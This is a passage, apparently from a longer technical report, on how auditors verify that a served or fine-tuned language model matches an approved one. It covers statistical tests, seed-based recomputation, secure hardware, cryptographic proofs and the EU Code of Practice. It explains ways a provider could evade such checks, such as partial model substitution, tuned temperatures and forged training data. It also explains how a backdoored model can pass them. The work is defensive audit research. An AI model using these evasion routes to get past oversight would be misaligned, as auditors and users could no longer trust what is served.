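Two-sample tests work best when the reference model's weights are public. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies run them for customers who lack the hardware. These customers see only the replies, so they can't tell whether a company runs the weights unchanged. But an auditor can download the same weights, run them and compare the replies with the company's. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues did this for 31 commercial services and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta released.

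### A distance between two sets of replies

Their method, Model Equality Testing, compares the reference distribution P with the service's distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that

π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x)

for every prompt x and reply y, where π is the prompt distribution. The alternative is that the two sides differ for at least one prompt and reply.

The services return only text, so the auditor can't compare the probabilities directly. The test instead checks whether replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do. It measures resemblance with a kernel, a function k that gives a similarity score to any two replies. For a single prompt, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

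MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are independent replies from the reference, z and z′ are independent replies from the service, and E stands for the average. If the two distributions are equal, all three averages are the same and the MMD is zero. For several prompts, the test averages the MMD over the prompt distribution.

Gao and colleagues got the best results with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If each word is a token, "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match at three of four positions and score 3. "The cat sat down" and "Today the cat sat" score 0, although they share three words, because the extra word at the start shifts all the others.

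Suppose a prompt asks for a coin toss, and the reference answers "heads" 50% of the time and the service 60%. Two replies from the reference match with probability 0.50, two from the service with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. Adding the squared differences in the frequency of each answer, 0.1² + 0.1², gives the same number. For longer replies, the Hamming MMD is the sum of these squared differences over all tokens and positions. Gao and colleagues also rescale the kernel, which changes only the units.

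Even if the service is faithful, the estimated distance from a limited number of replies will rarely be exactly zero. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor can pool all the replies, repeatedly split them at random into two new groups, and calculate the distance between the groups each time. If the null hypothesis is true, the real grouping is one of many equally likely ones. The p-value is the share of random groupings whose distance is at least as large as that of the real grouping. If 12 out of 1,000 reach it, the p-value is 0.012 and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. An auditor who has the weights can also draw many pairs of samples from the reference model and measure the distance within each pair, as Gao and colleagues mostly did. Unlike a classifier two-sample test, neither procedure requires setting aside replies for training.

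### What 250 replies can detect

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They asked each model to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten replies per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions at the 5% significance level. The table below shows how often the test reported a difference for some of the models. The last column compares the original model with itself, so it shows the false alarm rate.

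| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

At the median power, an unmodified model is about four times as likely to pass as an altered one (95% against 22.6%). A pass is useful evidence against a typical alteration, though far from proof. But for 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B, the two probabilities are 95% and 92%, so a pass is almost no evidence against that alteration.

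The test was also weak against "fp16" versions, which store each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. More replies improved its power only slowly. Other two-sample tests could detect this change every time with enough replies, so the replies did differ, but the Hamming kernel captured little of the difference.

Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a very small learning rate. The test had more than 50% power after one pass through the data (42 training steps), even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test also detected nearly every replacement of one model by another. Its power fell to about 75% only for pairs within the Llama family.

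These results are the best practical argument for behavioural testing. An auditor can often detect the differences that ordinary engineering introduces from only a few hundred replies, because these differences, unlike a cryptographic backdoor or a rare trigger, affect many replies.

### The audit of 2024

Between early July and late August 2024, Gao and colleagues collected replies from nine companies that each offered up to four Llama models. They tested all the services on Wikipedia passages. For the two smaller models, with 8 billion parameters each, they also used programming problems from HumanEval and chat instructions from UltraChat. The most expensive test of one service on one set of prompts cost $0.93.

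Many companies run models at 16-bit precision, and Gao and colleagues did not want to flag a service for a difference the industry generally accepts. They therefore compared each service with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference and counted a rejection only if both comparisons rejected equality at the 1% level. They repeated this on ten samples of replies and flagged a service if at least five led to a rejection.

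Perplexity's services failed the test for all four models, Amazon's for three, Groq's for two, and those of Fireworks and Replicate for one each. On the Wikipedia passages, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the published weights, about as far as those weights were from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from another company. Perplexity's replies to the same prompt were also unusually similar to each other, which suggests that the service was sampling from a narrower distribution than the published weights give. The test can't show whether these differences came from a deliberate change or a mistake.

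The other 20 services passed, which means only that this procedure did not flag them. A service running 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B would almost certainly have passed on the Wikipedia passages, because the test detected that change only 8% of the time even at the more lenient 5% level. Together.ai disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its services passed on every set of prompts. (Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai, which did not see the results before publication.) Gao and colleagues also set no equivalence margin, so a pass did not establish that any difference from the published weights was below a particular size.

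The results also depended on the prompts. Three of the six flagged services for the 8-billion-parameter models passed on Wikipedia passages and failed only on programming problems or chat instructions. Ten of the 20 unflagged services ran the 70-billion-parameter models, for which the published audit results cover only Wikipedia passages. Some of those ten services might also have failed on code or chat.

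The audit is now more than two years old, and its verdicts are weak evidence about the same companies today. Anyscale withdrew its service while the audit was under way, and by October 2024 Together.ai had changed the standard text it adds around users' prompts. Later checks of other models and services still find mismatches. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested four services with small open models, and two differed clearly from the published weights.

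By 2026, much of the concern had moved to relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can charge for the advertised model while sending requests to a cheaper one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) compared 28 relay services with the official ones and flagged seven, two of them close to the cut-off. Six of the seven claimed to serve Claude models. Services advertising GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all passed.

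### Zero distance between different models

The Hamming kernel misses some differences between models, no matter how many replies are sampled. It compares how often each token appears at each position but ignores which tokens appear together. Suppose a medical assistant recommends either "drug A, 10 mg" or "drug B, 50 mg", each half the time. A faulty version recommends "drug A, 50 mg" or "drug B, 10 mg", also half the time each. Both versions name each drug in half of their replies and each dose in half of their replies, so the Hamming MMD is zero. But they never give the same reply, so their total variation distance is 1.

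Other kernels don't have this problem. For example, a kernel that scores identical replies 1 and all others 0 gives a distance of zero only if the two distributions are equal. In the medical example, the distance would be 1. But long replies are almost never identical, so a sample of a few hundred usually contains no matches to count. Because their kernel is much better at detecting common differences with few replies, Gao and colleagues chose it even though it can miss some others completely. This choice is sensible for finding careless companies, but an auditor shouldn't read a distance near zero as a measurement of how similar two models are.

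A large distance can also be unimportant for some purposes. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of services or model versions with the difference in their accuracy on HumanEval. In a linear fit, distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some mismatches occurred because both models did badly. For example, Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B wrote incorrect code, while the 4-bit version of the same model produced strings of exclamation marks. The distance between them was large, but both had an accuracy below 10%.

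In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same short prompts to seven services hosting DeepSeek models and compared the frequencies of each service's answers with the probabilities from a trusted reference. They found an even weaker connection, with little detectable relationship between a service's average deviation from the reference and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

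They also had each service write long passages and measured how improbable each passage was under the reference model. Services whose worst passages deviated strongly did less well on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for software agents, as the agents' exposure to the service increased. Wu and colleagues suggest that long tasks are more sensitive to occasional severe deviations. An agent that calls a model hundreds of times has many chances to get a bad reply, and one may be enough to ruin the task. Seven services are too few to establish this link, but the result is a good reason to examine the worst passages as well as the average.

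An auditor who cares about accuracy or safety therefore has to measure it separately. A failed equality test is a reason to repeat the original evaluations on the served model, because the earlier results may no longer apply, but it does not show that the model has become worse.

### Rejecting a harmless difference

A strict equality test can also reject a service over differences nobody would care about. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the Hamming test found a difference in every trial. They suspected the cause was a missing space at the beginning of the service's replies, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21.1%.

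They also ran the same models on two graphics chips, the A6000 and the A100. The Hamming test should have reported a difference in about 5% of trials, but it did so in 14.2% for Llama and 13.8% for Mistral. A likely cause is rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different chips add in different orders, which can slightly change a token's probability. Occasionally that changes which token the model picks, and every later token may then differ too.

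The auditor can also introduce differences. The standard software for Llama-3.1 inserts the current date before the user's prompt, but Gao and colleagues noticed that the services' token counts matched the Llama-3 format instead. They therefore used the Llama-3 format for their reference. Otherwise they might have blamed the services for a difference caused by their own set-up.

Fang and colleagues tried Model Equality Testing on honest services that use different settings. They gave five models various role instructions, retrieved documents and temperatures, which control how random the replies are. In 29 of 30 cases, the test rejected a service running the correct model. When both sides used the same settings, it did so in only one of 16 cases. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reports that changed settings can also cause rejections in a newer test that compares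 replies to a set of short probes.

Fang and colleagues count these 29 rejections as false alarms, but the rejections are errors only if the auditor is asking which model is running. An instruction to act as a medical adviser changes the distribution of replies, and Gao and colleagues' null hypothesis is about that distribution. An auditor who approved a model together with its instructions and settings would want to know if either changed.

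Rounding is a more basic problem for a strict null hypothesis. Two copies of a model running on different chips can round differently, so their output distributions are almost certainly not exactly equal, and any test sensitive to all differences will eventually reject equality if it has enough replies. The auditor can separate rounding from other causes more easily if the company shares its random seeds. Gao and colleagues accept both 16-bit and 32-bit weights, which deals with one known harmless difference. To deal with all harmless differences, the auditor must either use a measure that is less sensitive to them or state how much change is tolerable.

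### Ranking replies instead of matching them

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, takes the first approach. For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the service and 100 from the reference model:

1. At each position of a reply, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The auditor notes the rank of the token that actually appears there.
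2. The average of the logarithms of these ranks is the reply's score. A reply made of predictable words has a low score.
3. The auditor finds where the service's reply falls among the 100 reference replies when all are sorted by score, breaking ties at random.
4. After 100 prompts, the auditor tests whether these positions are spread evenly from lowest to highest.

If the service runs the reference model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so about ten of the 100 replies should be among the lowest tenth. If 30 are, the service is giving more predictable replies than the reference model. The missing space had little effect on this test, which rejected Hugging Face's service in 18.8% of trials even before the correction. The test also needs only one reply per prompt and can use ordinary user questions, so a company can't recognise it by repeated prompts.

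Any such test is weaker when a company sends only some requests to a different model, so Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every share of altered replies, from none to all. On this measure, the test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, at least 0.86 for models with a hidden prompt that encouraged harmful answers, and between 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit versions. The Hamming test scored no higher than 0.16 on the 8-bit versions, so neither test reliably detects mild quantization.

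The score reduces each reply to one number, and replies with very different meanings can have the same number. The test also requires the reference weights, so it cannot be used on models like Claude or GPT.

### Testing one behaviour with a stated tolerance

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows a stated amount of change. A scoring program rates every reply from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two models' score distributions is at most ε, a tolerance the auditor chooses.

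The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the models differ. Before each new prompt, a small neural network φ, trained on the earlier scores, decides how to bet. If the reference's reply then scores b and the candidate's scores b′, the test multiplies the gambler's money by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money with any strategy. The probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1/20, so the auditor can report a change at that point with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The limit holds no matter how often the auditor checks the total, which helps when monitoring a service over months.

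Suppose φ(b) − φ(b′) is 0.1 for every prompt. With no tolerance, the gambler's money grows by 10% each time and passes 20 dollars after 32 prompts. With ε = 0.05, it grows by about 4.6% each time and takes 67 prompts to pass 20 dollars. With ε = 0.1, the gambler slowly loses money, and the test never detects a change.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during training. Using up to 2,000 replies, the test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama-3 8B in almost 80% of runs. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared the original models with themselves.

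This test requires the auditor to show that the change exceeds ε, unlike an equivalence test. If the auditor stops after 50 prompts without reaching 20 dollars, the candidate may still have changed by much more than ε. The result also covers only the behaviours that the scoring program rates, so a model could pass on toxicity and still give dangerous medical advice in polite language.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

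Fang and colleagues' method, knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, tests only a model's recall of facts, not its style. Most models can recall common facts, and hardly any answer consistently about very obscure ones. For some questions between these extremes, one model always gives the same answer, right or wrong, while others often give a different one.

The auditor has the reference model propose hundreds of such questions with numerical answers, and keeps the ones the model answers the same way under different prompts and settings. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the four reference models later repeated 84% to 93% of these answers, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. The auditor then measures how often the reference model's new answers differ from its earlier ones, and flags a service whose answers differ from those earlier ones significantly more often.

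For GPT-5.4, the test used 317 questions, and the reference changed its answer on about five of them (1.6%). To allow for sampling error, the method uses the upper 99% confidence limit for this rate, about 4.1%. The test then flags a service at the 5% level only if it disagrees on at least 20 questions (6.3%). A service that disagreed on 15, three times as many as the reference, would pass.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 replacements of one model by a cheaper or similarly priced one. It raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, though those 16 alone are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. Later tests on a larger set of models added 28 comparisons without a false alarm. In the 30 cases with changed instructions and temperatures, this method rejected no honest services, while Model Equality Testing rejected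 29. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a cheaper kind of fingerprint, based on language models' tendency to give some answers more often than others when asked for something random.

These results show that black-box tests can reliably detect when a served model is a different model from the reference. An auditor who approved a model for its safety usually wants to know more specifically whether its safety behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without changing much of what it knows about minor bridges and small towns. A copy of the reference fine-tuned in this way would probably pass the test, just as the reference does under honest changes in settings, because its factual memory is largely intact.

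### Three faults at Anthropic

A served model can also differ from the approved one without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's replies in August and early September 2025:

- From 5 August, the company's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
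- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and some code contained obvious errors.
- A change to the software that picks each token exposed an older bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices.

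About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Users complained, but the company's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Unrelated conditions could also make the compiler bug appear or disappear, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Each fault had different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users had noticed something wrong.

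The number of requests needed to detect the first fault depended on where and when someone tested. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about 375 independent requests were enough for a 95% chance that at least one would go to the wrong server. In the worst hour, 18 were enough. On Google's cloud service, which also offered the model, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so an auditor there would have needed at least 750,000. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so a long conversation counted as little more than one independent request.

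Reaching a wrong server would not have been enough either, since most of its replies may have looked normal. The Hamming MMD would barely have changed, because it scales with the square of the share of altered replies. At 0.8%, it is about 1/15,600 of its value if every request had gone to the wrong server. Inspecting the weight files could not have revealed the compiler bug, because the error was in the software that ran them.

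Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) includes a comment by Mike Hearn criticising the apparent lack of unit tests, which check individual pieces of software, and the plan to rely even more on evaluations. His criticism fits the compiler bug well, because directly checking that the software always kept the most probable token would have given a much clearer result than looking for a drop in benchmark scores.

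In spring 2026, changes outside the model and its servers caused a similar problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints to three product changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from a conversation, and an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Customers who used the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so an auditor who tested only that interface would have correctly reported no change while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

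## Checking the computation instead of the answers

Tests of replies miss small changes because a language model has many legitimate replies to each prompt, so an auditor can check only whether a batch of replies is typical of the reference model. But an auditor who has the reference model's weights and knows which random numbers the company used to choose its tokens can work out what the reference model would have written and compare that with the company's reply token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), short for "divergence from reference", uses this idea in a test.

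### Fixing the random numbers

To choose a token, a model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Most serving software then multiplies a random number by the temperature, adds it to the score, and repeats this with a new random number for each token before picking the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. A random number generator produces them from a starting number called a seed, so two parties with the same seed get the same random numbers.

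Suppose the reference model is asked to toss a coin and gives "heads" a score of 2.0 and "tails" a score of 1.8, which correspond to probabilities of 55% and 45%. Without the seed, an auditor can learn almost nothing from one answer. If the seed adds 0.3 to "heads" and 0.9 to "tails", the totals are 2.3 and 2.7, and the only correct answer is "tails". A service that answers "heads" differs from the reference by 0.4, the gap between the totals. Karvonen and colleagues calculate this gap for every token, counting a match as 0 and capping extreme values, and then average over many tokens.

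The auditor feeds the prompt and the company's whole reply to the reference model, which computes the scores at every position in one pass. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the reply again. One unexpected token doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison, because the auditor judges each token given the text the company produced before it.

This test could expose the undetectable watermark if the provider had agreed to use a given seed. The watermarked model takes its random numbers from a secret function, so its tokens would often differ from the ones the agreed seed would produce. In the experiments, about 100 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed almost every time.

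### Allowing for rounding

Different chips and software round differently, so an honest company's scores rarely match the auditor's exactly. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same prompt produced 80 different replies, although the model always picked the highest-scoring token. In the coin example, rounding might change 1.8 to 1.79, which would not affect the answer. Rounding changes the token only when two totals are nearly tied. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest parties.

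The auditor runs the reference model on every combination of hardware and software they consider acceptable to learn how much disagreement is normal. They then flag a service only if its average difference exceeds that range. Choosing the acceptable combinations is much like setting an equivalence margin. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one standard software library caused differences about as large as those from storing the model's KV cache (its working memory) at 8-bit precision. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that library from the range, but note that users have to decide whether such a difference matters.

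The table shows how well the test worked for this model, the hardest of the three tried. Each number is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered version has a higher average difference than an honest batch, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit working memory | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
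| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The temperature change was hard to detect because the acceptable range covered several kinds of hardware. When the auditor and the company used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Averaging also missed a simulated bug that chose 1% of tokens at random from the two most probable, but counting only the largest differences detected it with 10,000 tokens. A check of that size costs a few cents at a few dollars per million tokens.

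Knowing the seed also makes cheating harder. A company could adjust the temperature of a 4-bit model until its replies were, on average, as probable under the reference model as the reference model's own. This defeated a test based on average probability, but not the seed-based test. A company could also use a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Hamming test lost almost all its power when only 20% of replies came from an 8-bit version. With the seed, a single reply of about 300 tokens is usually enough to identify a 4-bit substitute. If a fifth of replies come from the substitute, a random sample of 14 has a 95% chance of including at least one of its replies.

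Karvonen and colleagues also describe a version that compares activations. The company multiplies each list of activations by an agreed random matrix, which compresses several thousand numbers into a few while roughly preserving distances, and sends the result with the reply. With this method, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. But matching activations don't show that the model generated the reply, because a company could write any text it liked, run the reference model on it and send the resulting activations.

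In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five services that ran Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to 0, so they needed no random seed. Groq's replies were close to those of the published weights, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what the company advertised. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference.

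A dishonest company could pass such a test by using the approved model only for requests at temperature 0. To check ordinary requests, the auditor needs the company to accept a seed and disclose how it samples. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. The method requires the approved weights, so an auditor who holds them can use it but customers of a closed model can't.

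### Hashes and secure hardware

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. If the function is secure, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that the candidate's weight file is the approved one, bit for bit. Different hashes show only that the files differ, because rounding a single weight changes the hash as completely as retraining the model. A hash also doesn't show which file a company is running, so the company could show the auditor one file and serve another.

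Secure hardware can connect the file to the running service. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent chips. The hardware isolates the model and the customer's data from the machine's operator. In a procedure called attestation, it also measures the software at launch and signs the measurement with a key that the auditor can trace to the manufacturer.

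*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies hardware attestation to a model with secret weights and open-source server code. The server hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in the signed evidence, so the auditor can compare it with the hash of the approved weights. The auditor can trust the reported hash only because they can read the server's code and confirm that it computes the hash correctly. They must also trust the manufacturer's keys and assume that nobody has broken the hardware's protection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence also depends on an up-to-date list of approved software.

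This protection slows the model only a little. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 chip, secure mode reduced tokens per second by 15% for a single request and 3% for 64 simultaneous ones.

Attestation covers the sampling software too, so a server that added a watermark would not match the approved measurement. But it can't detect a fault in the approved software itself, such as the compiler bug at Anthropic. Recomputing replies with separate software is more likely to find that kind of fault.

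### Proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor does not have to trust a chip manufacturer. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove that the committed weights, applied to a given prompt, produce a given answer. In a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. Software converts the model's calculations into equations over a finite field, the same kind of arithmetic as in the polynomial test. Most of the calculations are matrix multiplications, in which every entry of the result is a large sum. A protocol called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In each round, the company sends a low-degree polynomial and the auditor replies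 with a random number. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the proof shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

A company that claims a false sum has to send a wrong polynomial in some round, and the auditor will almost certainly catch it using random numbers, as in the polynomial test. This encoding therefore makes even one wrong calculation easy to detect.

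Proofs have recently become much faster to produce. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for Qwen2.5-32B, or about 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. This is 40 to 64 times faster than an important 2024 system, partly because of a faster chip. Sable does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, another recent system, hides them and takes a similar amount of time per active parameter. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text.

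*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes much less computation for a 7-billion-parameter model. The company commits to all the intermediate values, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along a path through the network, so the auditor checks only a sample of the calculation.

Rounding causes difficulties here too. Most proof systems verify a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while the company serves one that uses floating-point numbers. The two can choose different tokens, which leaves an honest company with no valid proof for the reply it sent. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical solution with two thresholds for how far a result may be from the exact one. The auditor always accepts an honest proof of a result within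 the smaller threshold and almost always rejects a result beyond the larger one, but there is no guarantee for results in between.

Song instead checks random samples of the calculation the company ran, allowing for rounding in each step. The method is meant for closed models and also covers hidden instructions and hidden reasoning. At the default setting, however, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Reducing this tolerance to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. The default is designed to catch companies that run a cheaper model to save money. A company that wanted to change the meaning of a reply might need to replace only one token, such as the "not" in a medical warning.

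### A valid proof from a backdoored model

All these methods can show that the approved model produced an answer, but not that it has no backdoor. Suppose the bank approves Snoogle's classifier and records a commitment to its weights. A customer later submits an application with a valid signature, and the classifier approves the loan. Snoogle can honestly prove that this decision came from the approved weights, because the backdoor's signature check is part of the approved network. The hash will match, attestation will succeed, and recomputing the decision will give the same result.

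If the hash, the serving software and the settings all match, the auditor can extend the approval without any behavioural tests, but the extended approval covers the same faults as the original. The auditor must also link the commitment to the reference model at the time of approval. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a proof of inference ties an answer to whatever weights the company committed to, not to any outside reference.

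### Proving how a model was made

A fine-tuned or distilled model is supposed to have different weights from the original, so the auditor can't verify it by matching hashes. The auditor can instead check a record of the starting model, data, and training steps the developer used to make the candidate. A developer can prove that this record is accurate while keeping the data secret. With the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof almost certainly fails if the developer uses a forbidden example, skips or reorders an update, or changes a training setting.

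Proofs of training are slow to produce because they must cover every step. Xia and colleagues list a system that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days. Proving the full training of a large language model is still impractical.

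The proof must also cover the random numbers, because the backdoor in the random-features network came entirely from tampering with them. To prevent this, the supplier can commit to the data and a random string before the auditor announces a second string. The training must then use a combination of the two strings, which neither side could control alone.

Someone could still manipulate the training data even if the random numbers are fair. The student that acquired a preference for owls from number sequences could have had a valid proof of training. For a distilled model, the record must therefore also identify the teacher, for example through proofs that the approved teacher generated the training replies. An auditor may also want to check the data without seeing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and the weights,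 proves that the training was correct, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs.

### Honest training on forged data

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show how a dishonest developer can exploit its control over the data. Their example is an insurance company that wants to deny as many claims as possible but must prove that its model is accurate on an auditor's test set. If the company sees the test set before it commits to a model, it can forge the training data:

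1. It copies the test claims, with the correct decisions, into the training data.
2. For each claim, it adds slightly altered copies, one just above and one just below the original value of each feature, all labelled "deny".
3. It honestly trains a decision tree on these data until every leaf contains only one kind of decision.

For 1,000 claims with 20 features each, the second step adds 40,000 forged records. The tree makes the correct decision on every test claim and denies any claim that isn't almost identical to one of them. The company can then give valid proofs of honest training and high accuracy. In one of Luck and colleagues' experiments, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new data from the same distribution.

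Comparing the training data with the test data might not reveal the forgery, because the company can add more copies of the test claims until the two sets look alike in standard statistical tests. A proof of privacy can also mislead the auditor. Some training methods add enough noise to hide the influence of any one record. If the company includes a person's record many times, the same noise protects that person much less, but the proof that the company added the noise is still valid.

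Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable to forged data, and three more would be if the auditor used public test data. The proofs were sound, but they established a property of one test set, and the auditor wanted to know how the model would behave in use.

The remedy is to test the model on new data independent of both the model and its training data. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test prompts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The computation required does not depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

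The score can measure refusals, and the same method can compare two committed models on the same prompts. An auditor could therefore test whether a candidate falls within an equivalence margin while its weights stay secret. But the proof covers only the prompts the auditor chose, so it is no better at finding rare triggers than an ordinary test of the same size.

### Sharing the work of an evaluation

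Using fresh test data makes every audit a lot of work, especially if people have to grade the replies. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the developer can do most of this work without the auditor having to trust the results. Let g be the gap between a score the auditor would accept and one they would reject. The developer's help reduces the number of replies the auditor has to grade from one proportional to 1/g² to one proportional to 1/g.

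In the simplest version, the auditor draws the prompts, the developer grades all the replies, and the auditor regrades a random selection. If g is one percentage point, the full sample contains about 10,000 replies. To raise the score by one point, the developer must falsely grade at least 1% of them, and regrading 300 replies finds at least one false grade with 95% probability. Spot checks work here because the developer must falsify many grades to change the average, whereas a backdoor can do harm with a single trigger.

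The auditor still has to draw the full sample of prompts, unless a program generates them from random numbers that the developer can't control. The model must be fixed before the prompts are drawn. Honest graders may also disagree, which makes false grades harder to recognise. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for this case works only if the gap g is more than twice the average disagreement. If the developer's and the auditor's graders disagree on 1% of replies, the auditor can use the protocol only for gaps larger than two percentage points.

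## The EU test for a model that is similarly safe

A developer that releases many versions of a model can't easily repeat a full safety assessment for each one, so regulators also have to decide when an approval carries over. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that describes one way to meet these duties. It includes a rule that reduces a provider's work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

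Without this rule, a provider has to identify the model's systemic risks before release, evaluate the model and decide whether the risks are acceptable. The provider must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Independent evaluators also test the model, and under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The provider then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

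### The conditions

The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a candidate can qualify for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. A provider can use a model as the reference if:

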